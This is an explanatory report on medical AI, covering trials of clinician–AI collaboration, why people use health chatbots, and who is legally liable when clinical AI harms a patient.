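Physicians did better with the AI, whether they or the AI went first. Adding a physician to the AI made no detectable difference compared with the AI alone. The new design may explain why physicians gained more than in the 2024 trial, but they also had more practice with such tools. In this trial, 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in 2024.

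Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw it and fell in 8%.

These evaluations favour the AI because someone has already examined the patient, ordered the tests and written up the findings. In a clinic, the doctor does that work and may notice something that never reaches the software. A human reviewer adds most when she has information the AI lacks, or when she and the AI tend to make different mistakes. How much the AI helps a doctor also depends on how much she already knows. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the improvement.

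### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that doctors and AI work well together comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, reported in full in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026). In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard in much of Europe. In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, and they could all see the AI's scores and marks.

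Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and false alarms did not increase. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although this difference could be due to chance. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that AI reduced radiologists' workload by up to 44% in such trials.

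The trial shows that AI and radiologists work well together, which is what matters most to the women. It doesn't show that radiologists are good at catching the AI's errors. The extra cancers may be ones that radiologists would have missed if the AI hadn't flagged them. No group had AI alone, so the trial can't show what the radiologists added.

In another breast-screening study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist gave the second reading after a first reading by either an AI or another radiologist. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made it. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms than human first readers did, which left the second readers with more errors to correct. A different threshold for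 flagging a mammogram might have changed the result.

### Who should look first?

Schaffernak and colleagues found that patients trusted doctors more when the doctors judged first, but this order doesn't necessarily produce better diagnoses. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between the two orders, though physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also compared physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing an AI's suggestions with physicians who used the AI as they reasoned. Both groups did substantially better than physicians without the AI.

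Letting the doctor go first produces two independent opinions only if the AI doesn't see the doctor's answer. In a sample of Everett and colleagues' cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. The researchers had told the AI to ignore the doctor's diagnoses, but it seems to have copied them anyway. A patient might be reassured that the doctor and the AI agreed, even though the AI had mostly repeated the doctor.

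Whether doctors should see the AI's answer before or after forming their own probably depends on how good the AI is. Everett and colleagues tested an AI that scored well above the physicians, so its influence usually helped them. A weaker AI, or one that fails on a particular group of patients, may be less likely to mislead a doctor who has already committed to an answer.

Breast screening can keep the AI's opinion separate from the radiologist's. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which the double-reading study describes, AI replaced one of the two radiologists as an independent reader. Cancer detection stayed about the same, but 38% more mammograms went to arbitration, where radiologists settle disagreements. This takes more time, but disagreements automatically get a second look instead of depending on one reader to notice them.

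Software can also direct a doctor's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians consulted ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, although the true benefit could be from about 1 to 14 points. The traffic light could make rare errors easier to catch, provided that it flags them. It might work less well on natural errors than on planted ones, because different language models can make the same mistakes. A green light on a wrong recommendation could also make a doctor less careful than having no light.

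### Will doctors keep the skill to review?

Doctors may lose the skills that review requires if they get used to having AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

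The drop is worrying because the doctors were experienced and the study covered only a few months on either side of the change. But the researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors to AI at random, so the drop may have occurred because the patients examined without AI were different in the second period or the doctors were busier. The result also doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, since doctors may have found more adenomas in the examinations where they used AI.

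Review, though, depends on the doctor's unaided skill. If that skill declines, she will catch fewer of the AI's misses, and a hospital that tested its reviewers when it bought the tool would overestimate how well they protect patients two years later. Doctors in training may never acquire the skill. Atman's early-stage residents were the most easily misled, and they will need practice without AI to reach the level of their advanced colleagues.

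### Reassurance and protection

Patients can usually find out whether a doctor was involved but not how well the doctor checked. In the experiment by Bracic and colleagues, the clinician's presence in a described visit swayed people even though they weren't told whether the clinician would examine the rash or question the AI's diagnosis. A hospital could therefore gain patients' trust, and often meet a legal duty of human oversight, with a reviewer who approves almost everything.

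An arrangement can also protect patients well but reassure them less. The Swedish trial found more cancers with fewer radiologists reading most of the mammograms, but the Australian women in the experiment by Pearce and colleagues liked a programme less if AI replaced one of the two specialists. People may also react badly when they see a safeguard work. Kim and colleagues showed members of the public simulated ultrasound scans, and viewers thought less of a technician who made a mistake, even though it was corrected and the scan succeeded.

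A hospital can measure whether its own review protects patients by keeping both the AI's original output and the version the clinician approved, then comparing them with what later turned out to be true. This would show how many errors clinicians corrected and how many correct outputs they made wrong. For AI-written summaries like Camila's, the hospital could compare a sample of drafts and approved versions with recordings of the conversations. If the approved versions left out as many medication changes as the drafts did, the doctor's review would be reassuring patients without doing much to protect them.

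## Why do so many people take health advice from chatbots that no clinician reviews?

About a third of American adults ask AI chatbots about their health, even though no clinician reviews the answers and no hospital chose the product. Most of them also see doctors, and many have little trust in the answers, so their chatbot use seems to be weaker evidence than it first appears against the claim that patients trust medical AI because of the clinicians and institutions around it. The strongest evidence against that claim comes from the minority who act on a chatbot's advice without seeing anyone, since people who need those safeguards should avoid a tool without them.

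### What people ask, and what they do next

PBS (2026) carried an Associated Press story about Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old Texan who takes weight-loss injections. When she has a question about a symptom, she asks ChatGPT instead of calling her doctor.

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of US adults said in June 2026 that they used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024.

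Most of these people still consult doctors. In a poll from February and March, KFF (2026) found that 32% of adults had used AI for health information in the past year, while 80% had asked a health professional. Of those who had asked AI about their physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor. About 12% of all adults, and 21% of those under 30, had asked AI about their physical health and not followed up. People who asked about their mental health were less likely to follow up with a professional (42%).

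Someone who asks a chatbot which foods contain iron doesn't need a doctor afterwards, so these figures overstate how often chatbots replace care. In *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, the polling company Gallup and its partner West Health asked a stricter question, whether people had skipped a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of what AI told them. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report that 14% of recent users said yes.

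The 14% of users who skipped a visit after consulting AI are estimated to represent 14 million adults. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) puts the number of users at just over 66 million, and 14% of that is about 9 million, so the larger estimate probably uses a broader definition of a user. Nobody knows how many of the skipped visits were necessary, and a chatbot does no harm when it correctly tells someone with a cold to stay at home. In the same poll, 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe, but that figure leaves out unsafe advice that users didn't recognise.

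There is less evidence on how often people follow the advice. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 people online, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. About 48% of the chatbot users followed the advice and 19% cross-checked it. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites. With only 63 chatbot users, these percentages are rough.

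### Can people tell when the advice is wrong?

Polls about use can't show overtrust, because they don't measure whether the chatbot was right. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, compared people's opinions of medical answers with physicians' assessments of their accuracy. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, answer them too. Based on grades from four physicians, 56% of GPT-3's answers counted as high accuracy and 44% as low.

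In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing who had written them. The answers came from a pool of 90, split equally among doctors' answers, high-accuracy AI answers and low-accuracy AI answers. All the ratings below except the first are averages on a five-point scale.

| Rating | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
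| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, with no statistically significant differences. Trustworthiness ratings for the low-accuracy and high-accuracy answers differed by only 0.2 points, though readers who could judge accuracy would have rated the low-accuracy answers far lower. In another experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and their confidence was about the same whether they were right or wrong.

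The "low accuracy" answers weren't necessarily dangerous, though. An answer could be labelled that way if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". The physicians also seem to have known that they were grading an AI. When other physicians graded the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been no worse than the doctors' answers. The doctors' writing was also a low standard for comparison. The published examples are terse and contain typing errors, and participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand than the AI's.

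The main experiment shows that people find it hard to judge the accuracy of medical advice by reading it. It doesn't show that they trusted AI too much, because they didn't know AI was involved. Someone who likes a chatbot's answers is probably judging their clarity and tone more than their accuracy. So even if people use chatbots because the answers seem good, that is weak evidence that they care more about accuracy than about safeguards.

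Language models have improved greatly since GPT-3. GPT-4 outscored physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues, but it worked from doctors' write-ups, whereas someone at home has to decide what to mention. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Kopka and colleagues, which found that language models were only moderately accurate at advising people whether to seek care. The review also found that researchers had mostly tested the software and lay people separately, so there is little evidence on how well people decide with a chatbot's help.

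A more accurate chatbot will mislead people less often, but people may be no better at noticing when it does. KFF found in May that 69% of people who used AI for health at least monthly felt confident they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true or false, compared with 51% of everyone else. Regular users may have learned from experience, but the people who guessed wrongly in Shekar's experiment also felt confident.

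### When the chatbot and the doctor agree

Many patients use chatbots to check or understand what a doctor has told them. To find out how this affects trust in doctors, Ding and Wang interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had used AI to interpret symptoms or get health advice, and then surveyed 546 people in January 2026.

Interviewees often said they trusted the doctor more when the AI agreed. One feared that a virus was causing their persistent stomach pain, but became more willing to accept the doctor's diagnosis after the AI and the doctor both blamed recent eating habits. In the survey, people who reported more agreement between AI and doctors also trusted doctors more (correlation 0.44). After the researchers controlled for people's ratings of the AI and how much it helped them understand their diagnosis, one extra point of agreement on a five-point scale was associated with 0.15 extra points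 of trust.

Only the interviews covered disagreements between the AI and a doctor. Patients rarely sided with the AI, and usually asked the doctor more questions or saw another doctor. One patient's dentist recommended pulling a tooth, but the AI had mentioned that irrigation might relieve the pain. The patient asked about irrigation, and the dentist agreed to try it. In the one serious disagreement, the AI suggested that a patient's pain could be shingles, while a doctor who saw no rash recommended a breast examination. The patient relied on another doctor to settle the matter. That doctor confirmed that shingles could cause such pain, and the patient lost some trust in the first doctor.

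These patients treated doctors as the final authority, as the relational claim would predict. But a chatbot's agreement with a doctor can reassure patients only if they already give its answer some weight, and no clinician or hospital had vouched for that answer. The chatbot was supporting trust in the doctor rather than the reverse. The survey respondents rated their trust in chatbots as a source of health information at 3.66 out of 5, close to their rating for doctors (3.82) and well above search engines (3.26).

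The survey is weak evidence about people who use chatbots instead of doctors, because every respondent had seen a health professional within the past six months. Respondents could also have consulted the AI and the professional about different illnesses. General positivity could explain the correlations here too, and the researchers didn't adjust for age, health or any other characteristic of the respondents.

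Many interviewees hid their use of AI because they feared the doctor would take it as distrust. Doctors can't correct advice they never hear about, so even if polls show that most people who consult a chatbot also see a doctor, a clinician may never review the chatbot's advice. Interviewees who did tell their doctors generally got fuller explanations, although patients may have been more willing to tell doctors who were easy to talk to.

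### Why people use advice they don't fully trust

People can rely on a chatbot without trusting it. In the survey that Raynes and Maese describe, 33% of recent users trusted AI's health information, 33% neither trusted nor distrusted it, and 34% distrusted it. Only 4% trusted it strongly. Since 14% had skipped a visit because of AI's advice, at least 10 of every 14 people who skipped one didn't strongly trust AI's health information. But they may all have trusted it a little, so the poll doesn't show that people skipped visits on advice they distrusted.

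The level of trust measured also depends on the wording of the survey question. KFF found that 69% of people who had asked AI about their physical health trusted it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, about twice Gallup's figure. Gallup offered a neutral answer, which a third of users chose. In KFF's survey, people with mixed feelings might well have chosen "a fair amount".

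Speed seems to attract more people than trust does. In the same KFF poll, these were the shares of AI health users who called each of the following a major reason for using it:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Wanted quick or immediate information or support | 65% |
| Wanted to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider | 41% |
| More comfortable looking things up privately | 36% |
| Got test results before they could discuss them with a provider | 28% |
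| Couldn't afford to see a provider | 19% |
| No regular provider, or couldn't get an appointment | 18% |
| Felt the information was as reliable as a provider's | 18% |

If most users saw chatbots as substitutes for doctors, many more would probably have chosen the last reason. Still, 65% called it at least a minor reason, so a belief that chatbots are reliable probably plays some part.

Poor access to care is a major reason some people ask chatbots for health advice. According to Raynes and Maese, 32% of recent users with household incomes below $24,000 had used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more. But poor access can't explain most of the use. Kikuchi and colleagues found that upper-income adults and graduates were more likely than others to use chatbots for health, and KFF found that people with and without insurance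 were equally likely to ask AI about their physical health. For mental health, though, 30% of uninsured adults had asked AI, compared with 14% of insured adults. Uninsured people tend to be younger, which may account for part of that gap.

Some people turn to chatbots because they have had bad experiences with clinicians. In the Gallup survey, 21% of recent users said they had used AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them. This fits the view that relationships matter to patients, but it also suggests that patients without a good relationship with a clinician may turn to an AI that no clinician reviews.

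Clear and friendly wording probably helps too. In *(Why) Do We Trust AI?*, Prakash and Das had 202 people in India try a self-diagnosis chatbot. Those who thought it more human-like, more informative and easier to understand trusted it more. Most of the Australians surveyed by Zhou and colleagues also preferred an AI's summary when they didn't know who had written it. Chatbot users know they are reading AI, but the labelling experiments suggest that this lowers people's opinion of advice only slightly. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to give people the same advice in a warm version and a dry one.

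The stakes also differ. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash can ignore the answer, ask again or see a doctor, but a patient usually has no such control over an AI that a hospital uses to read a scan, so it is reasonable to want more safeguards for the scan. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reports that more than half of Americans were open to AI analysing scans and lab results if a health professional supervised it, but that people were much more reluctant to let AI drive diagnoses. The difference in stakes explains well why people ask chatbots about diet, but explains less well why a quarter of adults use them to find out what is causing their symptoms.

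People can also be sincerely concerned, but not enough to change what they do. In the KFF poll, 41% of AI health users had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes. Of everyone who had done this, 65% said they were concerned about the privacy of such information, but only a quarter were very concerned. This is good evidence of a gap between opinion and behaviour, because the same people reported both. Comparing national totals is less reliable. Kikuchi reports that 72% of adults find it extremely or very important to know when a provider uses AI in their care, and 34% use chatbots for health, but as few as 6% of adults might belong to both groups.

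Technology companies are now encouraging people to share more health information. KFF notes that several major companies have recently launched health products that let users connect their medical records. The companies say some of these products don't use people's conversations to train AI. That promise is a kind of institutional safeguard for privacy, but it doesn't show that the advice is accurate.

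The polls are good enough to reject two simple explanations, that most users trust chatbots as they would a doctor and that most have nowhere else to go. They can't show how much speed, wording and low stakes each contribute, because people gave several reasons at once and may not know which mattered most. To help separate these reasons, researchers could give half of a group of chatbot users free access to a nurse who replies within minutes. If those people stopped asking the chatbot, they had probably been using it for speed and cost. If they kept asking it, they must have liked something else about it, such as its privacy or its manner.

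### Is familiarity changing what patients ask of clinical AI?

People who use chatbots for health trust them far more than people who don't. In KFF's poll, 69% of those who had asked AI about their physical health trusted it for health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. As with the Stanford survey, this may be because people who trust AI are more likely to try it. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of adults who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned.

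Acceptance of AI in clinics fell in one American poll as chatbots spread, which suggests that familiarity does not make people more willing to accept it. HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026) reports that the share of Americans open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, while KFF's polls show monthly use of AI for health information nearly doubling. Young adults are among the heaviest users of chatbots for health, yet they have also become more pessimistic about what AI will do for patients. In the June survey by Yam and colleagues, 47% of adults expected AI to worsen relationships between patients and doctors, while 10% expected it to improve them.

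Despite these trends, familiarity with chatbots could still change individuals' views, because the new users and the new sceptics may be mostly different people. Regular users might come to want less oversight because the chatbot has worked well for them, or more oversight because they have seen it make mistakes. Pew asked the same people about their chatbot use and about human oversight of AI in health care, so comparing their answers would show whether users want less oversight than non-users. To find out whether using a chatbot changes people's minds, researchers would need to question them before they start and again a year or two later.

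## Who is held responsible when medical AI harms a patient?

Patients tend to want both the hospital and the doctor held responsible for a mistake made with AI, and many want the developer held responsible too. In the United States and the European Union, an injured patient may be able to bring claims against all three. But each claim requires different proof, and all three can fail even if everyone agrees that the AI was wrong.

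### Whom patients hold responsible

Fransen, Kwee and colleagues (2024), in *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, surveyed 212 men who were about to have a prostate scan at one of three Dutch hospitals. If a computer program misdiagnosed them, 76% would hold the hospital accountable, 70% the radiologist and 55% the program's developer. The men answered a separate question about each party, so they could blame all three. The shares add up to about 200%, so on average each man held two of the three accountable. We don't know whom they would have chosen if they could name only one.

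In the Danish and Singaporean choice experiments, where responsibility mattered most, respondents could choose only between having a doctor or a machine held responsible. The Dutch answers suggest that many patients might also have accepted having the hospital held responsible.

Browning, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, asked 130 members of British prostate cancer support groups about AI that helps to read biopsies. Knowing who was ultimately responsible was important or very important to 82% of them, a larger share than for any other factor, including how the AI performed compared with a pathologist. In the same survey, 94% agreed that they would be comfortable with the AI but would want to know that a pathologist was responsible for the final report. Because that statement combined two ideas, men who would have been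 comfortable either way could not say so.

Koshmanova and colleagues interviewed 16 Belgian patients, who wanted an identifiable person to answer for decisions. One said, "There has to be a physician behind it." The patients forgave doctors' mistakes more readily than an AI's, apparently because a doctor can explain what happened.

All three samples are small and consist of men, most of them over 60, who had prostate cancer or were being tested for it. Other groups may divide the blame differently. Mihut, Pantea and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, surveyed 287 Romanian dentists, lawyers, forensic doctors and other people involved in health care. For harm from AI, 77.4% held the clinician responsible, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the healthcare institution. Many dentists own their practices, which may explain why so few respondents saw the institution as a separate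 party. Respondents also chose from a list, and people usually tick fewer items on a list than they agree to in separate questions.

### The claim against the radiologist

Suppose a woman has a chest scan. AI software marks it as clear, a radiologist looks at it and agrees, and nine months later another scan shows a lung tumour that was already visible on the first.

To win a malpractice claim against the radiologist, she has to prove negligence. Under both American and German law, this means showing that the radiologist owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The duty is easy to show because the radiologist took on the job of reading her scan. To show a breach, she needs evidence that a reasonably careful radiologist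 would have noticed the tumour. To show causation, she needs evidence that finding it nine months earlier would have made a difference. If the cancer had already spread by the first scan, earlier treatment might not have helped much.

In an American court, each side usually hires its own medical experts, and a lay jury decides whom to believe. A German court appoints an independent expert, whose opinion often settles the matter.

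When an AI and a radiologist both miss a tumour, the AI's mistake doesn't prove that the radiologist was careless, but it doesn't excuse the radiologist if the tumour was obvious. A negligence claim fails if most careful radiologists would have missed the tumour too. Patients who say in a survey that the radiologist should be accountable may therefore expect more than negligence law gives them.

The woman also needs to know what the software showed the radiologist. Every patient in the survey by Browning and colleagues thought there should be a record of the AI's output, and 85% wanted it to include all the details. Such a record could help either side in court.

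### The claim against the hospital

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for the negligence of its staff at work. If the woman proved that the radiologist was negligent, the hospital or its insurer would pay. In the United States, many radiologists work for independent practices, so the hospital may not be their employer. Courts in many states will still hold a hospital liable if it let patients believe that the radiologist worked for it.

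A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example if it installed the software without testing it on its own scanners, ignored reports of missed tumours, or gave its radiologists too many scans to check properly. A claim against the hospital can succeed even if the radiologist did nothing wrong, but the woman must prove that a reasonable hospital would have acted differently and that someone would then have found her tumour.

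The hospital holds most of the evidence about its AI's past errors, if any exists. Forty similar misses in the past year would make a patient's case much stronger, but only if someone had counted them. A hospital that never checks its AI's results leaves less evidence against itself, although a court might decide that failing to check was negligent.

### The claim against the developer

Product liability concerns the safety of the software rather than anyone's carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, explicitly covers software, including AI, from 9 December 2026. The patient must prove that the software was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was at fault.

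Software is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed tumour probably wouldn't make it defective, because nobody can expect a tool to find every tumour. The patient would have a better case if the software missed far more tumours than the developer had stated, or did much worse on patients like her. Courts must also consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed in that purpose. Lawyers could argue about whether that phrase covers software that looks for a cancer the patient already has.

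The directive makes it easier for the patient to prove her case. Once her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and she shows that they are likely. DataGuidance notes that she needn't explain how the AI works to show this difficulty. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

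*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review, describes a problem that these rules partly address. When nobody can see how an AI reached its result, it is hard to establish what caused an error and who is to blame. Even with the presumptions, the woman may struggle to prove the medical part of her case, that nine months made a difference to her cancer.

The developer can't reduce the compensation it owes the patient by arguing that the radiologist should have caught the mistake, because the directive rules out reductions for what a third party did or failed to do. It could still argue that the software wasn't defective because it instructed radiologists to check every result carefully. The patient's lawyers could reply that courts must consider how people can be expected to use a product, and that doctors in experiments have repeatedly accepted an AI's wrong answers.

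The new rules apply only to products that enter the market or come into use after 8 December 2026, so for years some patients' claims about older software will fall under the older law. Many countries are also late in adopting the rules. A late-summer update from the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed their laws and that twelve other countries had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not yet put a bill to parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). An EU directive normally binds governments rather than private companies, so patients in countries that are late will probably have to rely on existing national law for now.

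American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. If it does, an injured patient in many states would have to show that a safer design was feasible, or that the developer failed to warn of a weakness it knew or should have known about. The developer might reply that it had warned the doctor, which is usually enough for prescription drugs and devices.

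### The directive that Europe withdrew

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive would have made it easier to get evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims, such as one that a hospital used AI carelessly. Those claims still depend on each country's own law, so the woman in the example has no new help against the hospital, though she does against the developer.

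The European Parliament is divided over whether to revive the proposal. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members want a new liability law, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari says the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay.

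The EU's AI Act mainly regulates systems before they cause harm, and doesn't compensate injured patients. The revised Product Liability Directive already treats an AI developer much like the manufacturer of a physical product. The proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have helped patients most with claims against the people and organisations that use AI, such as clinicians and hospitals.

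### How jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

A radiologist's legal risk depends partly on whether the AI found what the radiologist missed. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in an experiment that NEJM AI published in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions. One version didn't mention AI, and the others varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether jurors learned about its error rate. These are the results that the university gives for the brain bleed:

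| What jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the case, but jurors were much more likely to blame the radiologist when the AI had found it. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty".

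The woman's missed tumour is more like the versions in which the AI was also wrong. The AI's agreement alone gave the radiologist little protection. With about 270 people per version, the gap between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance. Telling jurors how often the AI's all-clears were wrong made a much larger difference. Bernstein thinks people otherwise assume that AI is nearly perfect. A low error rate could also suggest to jurors that this bleed was unusually hard to see.

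In a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, the radiologist always missed a bleed that the AI had found. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available. That share fell to 53% when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. The German patients in the eye-clinic experiments likewise trusted doctors more when the doctors judged first. However, reading every scan twice takes time, and it didn't help the patient in this scenario.

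These mock jurors gave their verdicts alone after reading a short text. Real jurors hear experts and lawyers and then argue with each other, which could weaken or strengthen the effect. Most malpractice cases end in a settlement, but lawyers base settlements on what they expect a jury to do.

Tacconelli and colleagues found a similar pattern with treatment decisions. They repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and added German adults and German physicians, the group from which German courts draw their experts. In the experiment's scenario, a woman with ovarian cancer came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other reasonably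 careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Raters and dose given | AI had recommended this dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| US adults, nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians, standard dose | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| German physicians, nonstandard dose | 6.07 | 5.31 |
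| German adults, standard dose | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| German adults, nonstandard dose | 4.80 | 4.73 |

In every row, the decision seemed more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, although the difference was statistically significant in only four of the six. Among US adults, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose rather than the nonstandard one raised it by only 0.29 points.

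These results suggest that doctors may face more legal risk from rejecting AI's advice than from following it. Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments, says, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would instead discourage doctors from following AI, especially when it recommends something unusual.

Clinician review protects patients only if doctors are willing to overrule the AI, and the legal pressure against doing so is probably uneven. A radiologist who orders another scan after the AI gives an all-clear takes little legal risk, while one who dismisses an alarm may be sued. This adds to the incentive to order unnecessary tests.

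### Doctors who answer for systems they don't control

If doctors were responsible for every AI error, patients would have the identifiable person they ask for. But the doctor often didn't choose the software, can't inspect or change it, and may have had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake. The Belgian physicians interviewed by Koshmanova and colleagues accepted that they would remain responsible, but some resented it. One radiologist said that if doctors must supervise everything and still be responsible, the software is "not worth the money".

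Radiologists disagree about who should be liable. The review *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm from AI and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. The review also cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

A doctor who acted reasonably isn't negligent, even if the patient was harmed. A woman whose tumour was missed therefore gets no compensation if the radiologist was careful, the hospital had tested the software and the software was as safe as anyone could expect. The same could happen without AI, when a careful radiologist misses a faint tumour. But AI makes it harder for her to find out whether anyone was at fault, because there are more parties to investigate and much of the evidence is technical.

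There is still good reason to keep doctors liable for careless review. A radiologist who approves an AI's results without checking them has failed at a task entirely within their control, and removing liability would weaken one incentive to check. It is much harder to justify blaming a radiologist for an error that careful colleagues would also have missed.

Accountability can also be shared. A doctor could explain to the patient what happened, the hospital could fix the fault, and the hospital or the developer could pay compensation. The survey questions about who should be "accountable" or "responsible" didn't separate these tasks, so patients who want a doctor to be accountable for the AI may not insist that the doctor also pay.

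### Who should pay?

Shared liability would divide the cost among the doctor, the hospital and the developer according to their part in the harm. It fits the Dutch patients' answers and gives everyone who can prevent an error a reason to do so. However, each party can blame the others while the patient waits. Joint and several liability reduces this problem by letting the patient claim the full amount from any liable party, which must then recover the others' shares. The revised EU directive applies this rule to companies liable for a defective product, but not to a doctor or hospital that merely used the product. Many American states have restricted joint and several liability.

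No-fault compensation schemes would pay injured patients without requiring proof of negligence. New Zealand and the Nordic countries already compensate many patients this way. Payment can be faster, and doctors may find it easier to admit mistakes. Such schemes also suit errors that nobody can trace through an opaque model. However, someone must still decide whether the injury came from the care or from the disease, which is the hardest question when a tumour is missed. Patients may receive less money than a court would award, and may never learn what went wrong. Developers would also have less reason to improve their software unless those with worse records paid more into the compensation fund.

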